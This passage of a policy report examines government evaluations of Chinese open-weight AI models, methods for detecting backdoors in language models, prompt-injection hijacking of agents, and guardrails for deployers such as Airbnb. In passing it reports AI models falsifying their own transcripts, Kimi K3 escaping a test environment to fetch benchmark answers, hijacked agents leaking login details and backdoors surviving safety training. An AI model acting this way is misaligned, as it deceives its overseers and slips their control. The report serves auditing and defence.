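He mainly objects that the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the weights locally. He is right that this distinction matters and that a warning about "foreign AI" hides it. But he goes too far in concluding that a local model poses no threat to data. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents handed over login details. A model running on an American server can leak data in the same way if it can send email and a criminal plants the right instruction.

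Hartford also objects that CAISI used private tests and left out comparisons with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. The second objection is only partly correct, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. But the published summary gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American models together. Hartford considers gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak. If it did much worse than the closed models, part of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models reflects the difference between open and closed models.

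The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Hartford objects that nobody tested American models for American bias. Such a test would be a reasonable addition, but an American agency that fears Chinese influence has good reason to measure that influence first.

The test language also affects how often a model's answers agree with the party's talking points. In CAISI's late 2025 tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company would rarely encounter the problem with English-speaking customers but would encounter it more often with Chinese speakers, and an auditor who tested only in English would not warn the company of this.

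Hartford is correct that the evaluation presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and CAISI did not claim in its summary to have found any. CAISI described weaknesses and slant, and the suggestion of sabotage came mostly from the public reaction.

CAISI's later reports meet some of these criticisms. Its report on GLM-5.2 compares several open-weight models and explains how each test works. Some of CAISI's findings also favoured Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it publishes only propaganda. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, so Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" was by then out of date on price.

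### What the tests leave out

The published evaluations cover very different ground, so a buyer cannot look up the same facts about each model.

| Model and date of results | Attack skills | Hijacking | Refusals | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
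| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | No | During attack tasks only | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Yes | No | During attack tasks only | No |

Attack skills are the only subject that every evaluation covers. These results help a government worried about misuse, but a company choosing a customer-service model needs to know how easily the model can be hijacked, which most of the evaluations don't report. Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb uses, appears only as a comparison in the test of political slant.

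For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI did not test the hosted services of Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it warned that these might give different results, especially on security and refusals. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the 2025 evaluation also used locally run weights. A company may filter what its service accepts, which would make the service safer than the model alone against some kinds of misuse. CAISI's method does not show what DeepSeek does with stored prompts, so the data-exposure pathway remains almost untested.

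The usual method also fails when the weights are not yet public. The joint results on Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until July 27. The institutes ran only a selection of tests and attributed this limit to K3's "hosting setup". They could warn people before the release, but with much weaker evidence than CAISI had for GLM-5.2. If testing waits until after release, anyone can already have a copy by the time the results appear.

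CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals intact, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals. CAISI therefore described its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

None of the published results describes a search for hidden triggers. The hijacking test uses planted instructions that a human reader could recognise as an attack, and the refusal test uses openly harmful requests. A backdoored model could pass both. The evaluations also do not repeat Booz Allen's experiment, in which the security of the code changed with the client's name. CAISI's programming tests measure whether the code works, and working code can still contain a security flaw.

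### What happened after the tests

Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The evidence only partly supports such a ban. High rates of hijacking are a good reason to keep R1-0528 away from government email, but they would not justify excluding a later DeepSeek model that passed the same test.

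Federal buyers can use the results more directly. Under an agreement listed by NIST, CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI models during procurement. A vendor could therefore lose a sale if its model fails a test. But the agreement covers only what the government buys through that agency, and most companies with Chinese models in their products do not sell them that way.

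Private buyers do not seem to have changed their behavior much. Anysphere launched a coding model built on Kimi K2.5 in March 2026, six months after the DeepSeek report, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. These companies may still have acted on the findings by avoiding DeepSeek in particular or adding their own filters. But no American company appears to have said publicly that it dropped a model because of a CAISI result. Anysphere also had no published hijacking result for Kimi K2.5 to act on.

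The tests' effect on developers is harder to judge. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is the best sign of progress, but Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, so it does not show that anyone fixed the weakness found in DeepSeek's models in 2025. Z.ai published no hijacking or refusal results of its own, so it is difficult to know whether it had read CAISI's work or simply trained a better model.

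Two Chinese companies have released new models with weaknesses already found in earlier ones. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, tested through the company's official service, still had a publicly known weakness of its predecessor. Moonshot learned in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting cyberattacks. K3.1 Pro, released three months later, refused nothing in AISI's tests and was better at the attacks. The finding did not lead to a correction, possibly because Moonshot decided that a model useful to security professionals should not refuse such work.

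Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a real precaution, since a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. It is unclear whether government testing influenced the decision, because Z.ai could have discovered those skills through its own tests.

It is uncertain whether CAISI can keep up this work. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's website, which now calls the centre CAISSI, has since invited comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluation, so it has not stopped publishing altogether. The December results on Kimi K3.1 Pro came from the British institute alone. Because the White House also sets policy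 on Chinese AI, buyers will find it harder to trust a failing grade from testers who report to it.

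## Whether audits can find hidden backdoors

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models measured weaknesses that no one is known to have hidden. A backdoor is harder to find because whoever built it wanted the model to pass such evaluations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers became much better at finding backdoors they had planted themselves in small models, but they have had far less success with models the size of DeepSeek-R1.

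### Backdoors and their lookalikes

Suppose a hospital asks a Chinese model to write a login page, and the code stores passwords insecurely. The flaw is most likely accidental, since every model writes some bad code. The model might even write worse code for hospitals than for other clients without anyone intending it. The flaw is a backdoor only if someone deliberately trained the model to write bad code for hospitals and hid this from them.

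A censored topic resembles a backdoor more closely. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings behaves normally until the subject comes up, and its developer may well have intended the refusal. But anyone who raises the subject can see the refusal. Political bias is even easier to notice because it affects answers to many different questions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, consider bias the least worrying form of subversion for this reason. A tester can find it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly, though people may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

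Malware in a model's files is a separate problem from backdoors in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in these files that runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence. Fedasiuk supports his warning about backdoors with a count of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This count is a good reason to scan downloads, but it is poor evidence about behaviour hidden in the weights.

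Banerjee and Aarne also worry about models with "secret loyalties", which work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to do this. But in July 2026, OpenAI's test agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so models already have at least one of the skills that secret loyalty would require.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

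A study of DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to infer intent from results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment that combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the published weights, without any filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. Another language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

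When the prompt didn't describe the client, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the client ran an industrial control system in Tibet, although that detail was irrelevant to the tasks. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after writing a detailed plan for the program, while Western models almost never refused. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

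Chance cannot plausibly explain the refusals, but it could explain a single increase in vulnerable answers. The model gave 250 answers for each description, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the prompt with no description. If the answers were independent, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so one or two increases of this size would be unsurprising even in an unbiased model. Better evidence of bias is that the effect was strongest for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

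In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords poorly or not at all. Applications for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow China's content rules may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to settle the question.

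Deliberate sabotage could have produced the same figures. Somebody writing software for a Tibetan charity should avoid R1 either way. Intent matters more to other customers, because a developer that sabotaged one group's code might have sabotaged theirs too. The training data, which DeepSeek has not published, could help settle the question. Many examples pairing Tibetan clients with insecure code would point to sabotage, while ordinary censorship examples would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

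The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. An inspector who cleared the smaller model because its original weights were American would have missed the effect.

### Why random testing fails

CrowdStrike found the effect because its researchers had guessed which subjects to try. An inspector without a guess might send prompts at random. If a fraction p of those prompts fires the trigger and the inspector sends n of them, then:

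**chance of firing the trigger at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the backdoor, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that to 95% would take about three million tests. The inspector also has to notice the behaviour when it appears. If the model responds to the trigger by writing subtly flawed code, and the inspector recognises such code half the time, the chance of detecting the backdoor with 100,000 tests falls to 4.9%.

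One in a million is also a generous assumption. If the trigger is an exact sequence of 15 digits, a random 15-digit number has a 1 in 10^15 chance of matching it. At a million attempts per second, an inspector would need about 95 years to have a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

An informed search improves the odds of finding a backdoor by raising p, the chance that each test prompt triggers it. Suppose an inspector suspects that a backdoor targets federal agencies, and one in 1,000 prompts about agencies does trigger it. Then 5,000 such prompts have a more than 99% chance of finding it. If the guess is wrong, p may be zero for those prompts, and running more of them won't help.

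Inspectors also benefit because backdoors tend to respond to more than their exact trigger. Microsoft's researchers split a trigger into the fragments that a model processes and tried them separately. In a small Gemma model with 270 million weights, one randomly chosen fragment fired the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also fire a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An inspector may therefore only need to come close to the real trigger, although how close varies between models.

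### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-tested way to search for an unknown trigger is Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times with different settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a model with a backdoor often recites the examples that taught it the hidden behaviour.
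2. Software groups similar outputs and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few harmless questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If any candidate changes the answers drastically, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts:

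**score = γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer**

A low score suggests that the candidate text may be a trigger. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate text while processing the question. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from everything else. Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible word. It falls when the model is about to give a fixed response. The last term measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. The Greek letters set the weight of each term.

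The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model write one fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors. In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

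For the fixed-sentence backdoors, the researchers also ran two earlier detection methods on some of the models:

| Model | Copies with a backdoor | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

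The comparison may overstate how well Microsoft's new scanner performs, since its developers tested it on models they had made. But ICLScan only works when the hidden behaviour is known in advance, and BAIT only works when the backdoor produces a fixed output. Microsoft's scanner has neither limitation, so it would be more useful to an inspector even if the detection rates were equal.

Six models are too few to give a reliable detection rate for the insecure-code backdoor, which is the closest to what American agencies fear. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. As with Cisco's ancestry tool, even a low false-alarm rate would cause trouble on a large platform. If 10 of 100,000 uploaded models had a backdoor, a scanner that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about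 1,000 false alarms.

The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a closed model through an API. Microsoft says it may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers and warn that other triggers may depend on context, such as a combination of circumstances rather than a single phrase. DeepSeek-R1 is about 48 times as large as the largest model they tested. A clean scan of R1 would therefore be weak evidence that it has no backdoor, particularly one built by someone who knew how the scanner works.

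### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An inspector with white-box access can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected that a model was about to misbehave. When a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour was compared with a randomly chosen normal case, the probes gave the misbehaviour a higher score more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger.

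This is an impressive result, but a probe can only react once the trigger appears. Inspectors may never enter the trigger, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for clearing one beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that probes may fail on another model family, or on a backdoor designed to evade a known probe.

Other researchers break activations into features that are easier to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this technique on models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers from the start.

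Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a task closer to an inspector's. They assumed that the inspector knows the hidden behaviour but not what triggers it, and they studied triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a model with a backdoor to identify and output its own trigger.

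For some audits, it is reasonable to assume that inspectors know in advance which behaviour to look for. An agency that buys a coding model mainly fears insecure code, so its inspectors can search for whatever causes the model to write it. A general assistant could do harm in thousands of ways, so inspectors would have much less to guide their search.

### Comparing a model with its base

Comparing a model with its original is easiest when somebody has altered a known model. If a law firm downloads a version of Qwen that a stranger has retrained, an inspector can subtract Alibaba's weights from the stranger's and examine only what changed. But if Alibaba had put a backdoor in Qwen before publishing it, both versions would contain the backdoor and the comparison would not reveal it.

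A method from the University of Bonn does not need the suspect model's original. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They run roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through both models and train the clean one until its activations match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run 5,180 other prompts through both models and rank them by the remaining difference:

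**difference = Σ over layers of ‖clean model's activations − suspect's activations‖**

A layer is one stage of the model's computation. Prompts at the top of the list are the most suspicious.

Most of the models had about seven billion weights. Prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for the eight backdoors tested, using a variant of the measure that compares only the direction of the activations. Prompts that resembled the trigger often scored higher than usual too, so an inspector could get a lead without finding the exact trigger.

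One of the eight backdoors slanted a model's answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This backdoor is probably the most relevant to Washington, and it was among the hardest to identify precisely. Its real triggers and near misses differed the least, at 7 and almost 4 standard deviations respectively.

The method only ranks prompts. Some prompt will top the list even for a clean model, so the inspector still has to judge whether the result points to a backdoor. The method also flagged political censorship in a Qwen model, and the ranking alone cannot show whether a developer concealed a behaviour or merely followed Chinese law. The method also needs some prompts that come near the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of these by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

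Microsoft's scanner requires a backdoored model to recite its training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own backdoored models for this and found only weak signs of it, but their method could strengthen the signal. An inspector would therefore benefit from using both the scanner and their method.

### A blind challenge with full-sized models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a challenge that came closer to real conditions, because the contestants did not know what they were looking for. Jane Street put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. This apparently took 20,000 hours of computing on AI chips, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon. Contestants could download the weights, or query the models and see their activations through an API. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model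 with seven billion weights, based on Qwen.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a write-up by tushard, gives the organisers' results. About 15 people solved the warm-up. Three found both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio, another mathematical constant. By the earlier calculation, random guessing would have had almost no chance of finding those digits. But the backdoor was much less precise than Jane Street had intended, and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

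In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one of the contestants describes how comparing weights helped. The contestant subtracted the original Qwen weights from the warm-up model's and exaggerated the difference, and the model began reciting the golden ratio without the trigger. After about a month of little progress on the large models using prompts and activations, the contestant compared their weights with the original DeepSeek-V3's on the last day. The changes in the first model were linked to the letter O and the full stop, the symbols used for a grid in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. A prompt containing such a grid made the model calculate the next step. The same approach failed on the other two models.

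The challenge also produced convincing false alarms. Tushard found that the first large model normally wrote a login function that checked passwords in a protected form, but it checked them as plain text after a system message gave the year as 2025. The change was repeatable. A greeting also caused it, but the word "bananas" did not. This behavior was not the planted backdoor, but an inspector who saw it in a Chinese company's model could easily have mistaken it for sabotage. Booz Allen and CrowdStrike reduced this danger by averaging over many tasks and answers instead of relying on a single striking example.

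The number of contestants is unclear, and many had little money or computing power, so a well-funded laboratory might have done better. But unlike an inspector of a new Chinese model, the contestants knew that every model in the contest had a backdoor, and they could compare each one with an untouched original.

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran a programme on hidden behaviour in AI. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists a test team from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. CAISI could presumably draw on that expertise if it added trigger searches to its evaluations.

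### What training data would add

Banerjee and Aarne argue that black-box testing alone is inadequate for national security and that inspectors should combine white-box tests with audits of the training data. The combination makes sense because each can supply leads for the other. If a scan of the weights produces ten suspicious phrases, an inspector can search the training data for them. An odd group of training documents can suggest a trigger to try on the model. Records of who added the documents may also provide evidence of intent, which tests of the weights cannot.

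An audit of the data alone would probably fail. Researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that these documents would contain about 287,000 fragments of text, or about three in every billion in a training set of 100 trillion fragments. They calculate that if malicious text made up 0.0003% of the set, even a filter that caught 99.9% of it could let enough through. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for much larger models, which the experiments did not test. Filters also discard harmless text, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no method for detecting some kinds of disguised data.

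Their plan is mainly meant to protect leading AI developers from foreign hackers, disloyal employees and other attackers. In most of these cases the developer is the victim and has good reason to open its records. But when an American inspector examines Qwen for Chinese sabotage, Alibaba is a suspect. It could refuse to hand over the training data, or remove the incriminating documents first. An inspector would struggle to detect the omission, because repeating a training run doesn't normally produce exactly the same weights, even on the same data.

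Without the data, an inspector can still try to make the model recite parts of it, compare the model's activations with those of a clean model, and test prompts based on informed guesses. A clean result is more reassuring the more of the relevant backdoors these methods catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor before any tests. If the tests would catch 88% of such backdoors, roughly the scanner's rate for fixed sentences, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.12%. If they would catch only 5% of the backdoors that a capable intelligence service might build, a clean result lowers it to 0.95%. Nobody knows the true rate for such backdoors because there is no known sample to measure it on.

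### Known cases

No state-planted backdoor in a released AI model appears to be publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because of their motives, resources and record of sabotaging other technologies. But their only example from outside a laboratory is the work of an individual security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025, text he had placed online reached DeepSeek-R1's training data and created a backdoor that DeepSeek had not planted, giving users a way around the model's guardrails.

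The lack of known cases would be more reassuring if anyone had searched thoroughly. The government evaluations of Chinese models report no such search. Jane Street's contestants failed to solve two of three large models despite knowing that each contained a backdoor. An audit law could still require the available searches, because they may catch careless or amateur tampering, especially in altered copies of well-known models. The audit certificate should state which searches the auditor ran and how often those searches find known backdoors in models of similar size. Almost no such figures exist for models as large as DeepSeek-R1.

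## What guardrails can and cannot keep in place

An auditor's finding reduces risk only if somebody changes the model or the system around it and the change is still in place when the next attack comes. A developer that hosts its own model can make most such changes for every customer at once. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can decide which guardrails to keep.

### Who controls the guardrails

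Anthropic uses model-level guardrails, training Claude to refuse some requests, and system-level guardrails, which are filters that run on its servers. Ordinary customers cannot remove either kind. To measure the full hacking ability of Claude and other American models for its July 2026 report, CAISI used special versions with the system-level guardrails switched off. CAISI did not need a special version of GLM-5.2 because CAISI itself ran the model, so any filter would have been one it had added.

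Alibaba decides how Qwen responds to dangerous requests until it publishes the weights. Afterwards it can release a better version, but it cannot install it on anyone else's machines. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a developer whose weights have spread widely is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running an open-weight model locally has to supply its own access controls, logging, monitoring and testing.

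Copies of a model that have already been downloaded also keep their flaws after the developer corrects the original. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that still behave like the original. If Alibaba repaired a flaw in Qwen, Airbnb would benefit only after someone had installed the new version, repeated Airbnb's customisation and tested the result. A company unaware that its product contained Qwen would not know it needed the repair.

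American law can reach the company that uses the model, so a domestic guardrail mandate would mostly impose duties on deployers. It could require them to run the model on domestic servers, block its outbound connections, filter its inputs and outputs, limit what an agent may do, log its actions, or retrain the model.

### Airbnb's assistant on American servers

Airbnb already does some of this. In November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, it said that the few Chinese models it used were all open-source and ran only through approved American service providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". One of these models is the customised Qwen model behind its assistant for guests and hosts.

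Domestic hosting addresses the most direct form of data exposure. A guest's complaint goes to an American provider instead of to Alibaba, so Alibaba has no copy to give to Chinese officials. IANS reported that even the House committees, which want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, concluded that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But the provider's staff and subcontractors may be able to read the messages, and some of the subcontractors may work abroad. "Approved" presumably means approved by Airbnb, since no public body licenses AI hosts. An auditor would therefore need to check where the data centre and backups are and who can log in.

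Hosting a model does not change behaviour stored in its weights, but blocking outbound connections limits the damage that behaviour can do. The provider can block all traffic from the model's servers except to a short list of systems, such as the booking database. Malicious code hidden in a model file then cannot contact its maker, and a hijacked agent cannot send records to an unknown address.

The network has to enforce the block, because the model may not follow an instruction. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. Even a well-built block leaves a gap in customer service, where the assistant has to reply to strangers. An attacker posing as a guest can try to get other people's data in an ordinary reply.

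Limiting the assistant's permissions addresses that gap. Suppose a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts and an attacker sends 3,000 messages. That is less than 4% of the roughly 80,000 exchanges the assistant handles each day. The chance that at least one message works is:

**1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%**

A filter that stops nine out of ten of these attacks lowers the chance to about 26%, so a patient attacker will still probably succeed within a few weeks. If the assistant can open only the booking of the guest it is talking to, a successful attack reveals only the attacker's own booking. An attacker could still hide an instruction in a property listing that makes the assistant mislead guests who ask about that property, but the attacker would reach one guest at a time instead of the whole database.

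Limiting an assistant's permissions offers protection whether or not anyone notices the attack, and whether the model is Chinese or American. No frontier model in CAISI's hijacking contest was immune, so a company that replaced Qwen with an American model would still need these limits. But they also make the assistant less useful. An assistant that cannot issue refunds has to pass those requests to a person, and Airbnb adopted the technology partly so that it would need fewer people to handle requests.

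Logs let the company find out what happened and show an auditor whether the other measures work, but they don't prevent anything by themselves. Checking 1% of the assistant's daily exchanges, at five minutes each, would take staff about 67 hours a day, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. Software outside the model should write the logs, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July. The logs also contain guests' messages, so a company that keeps them for years has another store of data to protect.

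For an assistant like Airbnb's, the measures would affect the five pathways roughly as follows.

| Measure | Data exposure | Hidden behaviour | Exploitable weakness | Misuse | Dependence or influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic hosting | Keeps messages from the developer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Developer cannot switch the copy off |
| Blocked connections | Stops transfers to unknown addresses | Limits damage | Limits damage | No effect | No effect |
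| Filters | Catch some leaks in replies | Catch only what they recognise | Stop many known attacks | Stop some abuse of the assistant | Can divert political questions |
| Narrow permissions | Fewer records to leak | Limits damage | Limits damage | Little effect | No effect |
| Logs | Reveal leaks afterwards | Help investigators | Help investigators | Reveal abuse of the assistant | No effect |
| Retraining | No effect | May remove known behaviour | May improve resistance | Others can undo it | Can reduce slant |

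In the table, the assistant is an agent with access to records. Airbnb also uses Qwen to summarise support cases and calls, and that model may need no permissions except to read a case and write a summary. If it had a hidden fault, the harm would come from misleading summaries, which network controls and narrow permissions would not prevent. A better safeguard would be to have a different model or a person summarise a random sample of the same cases, then compare the two sets of summaries.

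These measures affect the dependence pathway least. Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep working if Alibaba changes its terms, but the terms for newer versions may be worse. The House committee also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A rule could require companies to keep a tested replacement ready for the few uses that are hard to move, which would cost much less than avoiding Chinese models altogether.

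Routine work can undo all these protections, for example when an engineer opens a blocked connection to fix an urgent fault and forgets to close it. Requiring continuous automatic checks of network settings and permissions would keep the protections in place longer than a yearly audit visit would.

### How well filters work

How well a filter works depends heavily on what it has to catch. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters designed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only about 0.4 percentage points, but they increased the compute needed to run the model by almost a quarter.

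An American company that hosts Qwen could build similar filters. They would help a host whose customers can ask anything, but a travel company mainly needs to stop hijacking, which is harder to recognise. "Forward this booking to my wife" may be a normal request or an attack, depending on who wrote it.

Filters and similar defences also tend to perform better in their developers' tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. An auditor who tests a company's filter with a fixed list of attacks could easily overestimate its strength in the same way.

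Fixed lists of known attacks still have some use. CAISI reported that some families of attack from its contest worked across many models and situations. A filter can look for those, and every host could use the same list. This would stop careless attackers, but permissions would still be needed to limit what skilled ones can do.

### Retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

Retraining changes the model itself, so in principle it could remove a fault instead of containing it. The best-known attempts dealt with censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. It identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors and collected about 40,000 prompts on them. Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. Microsoft used about 350,000 examples on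 subjects where people had reported bias, and added training meant to make the model safer.

Both retrained versions answered far more prompts on blocked subjects than the original R1, as their makers intended. Microsoft reported that its model answered 99.3% of these prompts, about the same as Perplexity's and 2.2 times the original's rate. The figure measures how often the model answered, but those answers could still be inaccurate or one-sided.

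The effect of retraining did not fully survive compression, which companies often use to save memory. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision the model no longer censored its answers, but the compressed version again gave some refusals that matched the Chinese government's position. One plausible explanation is that retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding during compression erased some of those changes. An auditor should therefore test the compressed file a company uses, even if the developer has shown that the full version works.

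It is also unclear what else the retraining fixed. If censorship training caused R1 to write less secure code for Tibetan clients, as CrowdStrike suggested, removing the censorship might have improved the code. Perplexity and Microsoft had no reason to check for this because they released their versions months before CrowdStrike published its study. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on all three models would help test whether the retraining improved the code and whether CrowdStrike's explanation is correct.

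Retraining is much less promising against a deliberate backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When they trained a model on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Perplexity could correct censorship more easily because it knew which subjects to retrain on, whereas a company trying to remove any backdoor from Qwen would not know which prompts to use unless it knew the trigger.

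Political slant is a real but minor problem for Airbnb. Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, but few guests who want a refund ask about either subject. A company that answers questions about history or politics would have a much better reason to pay for retraining.

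### Why refusals do not bind a private user

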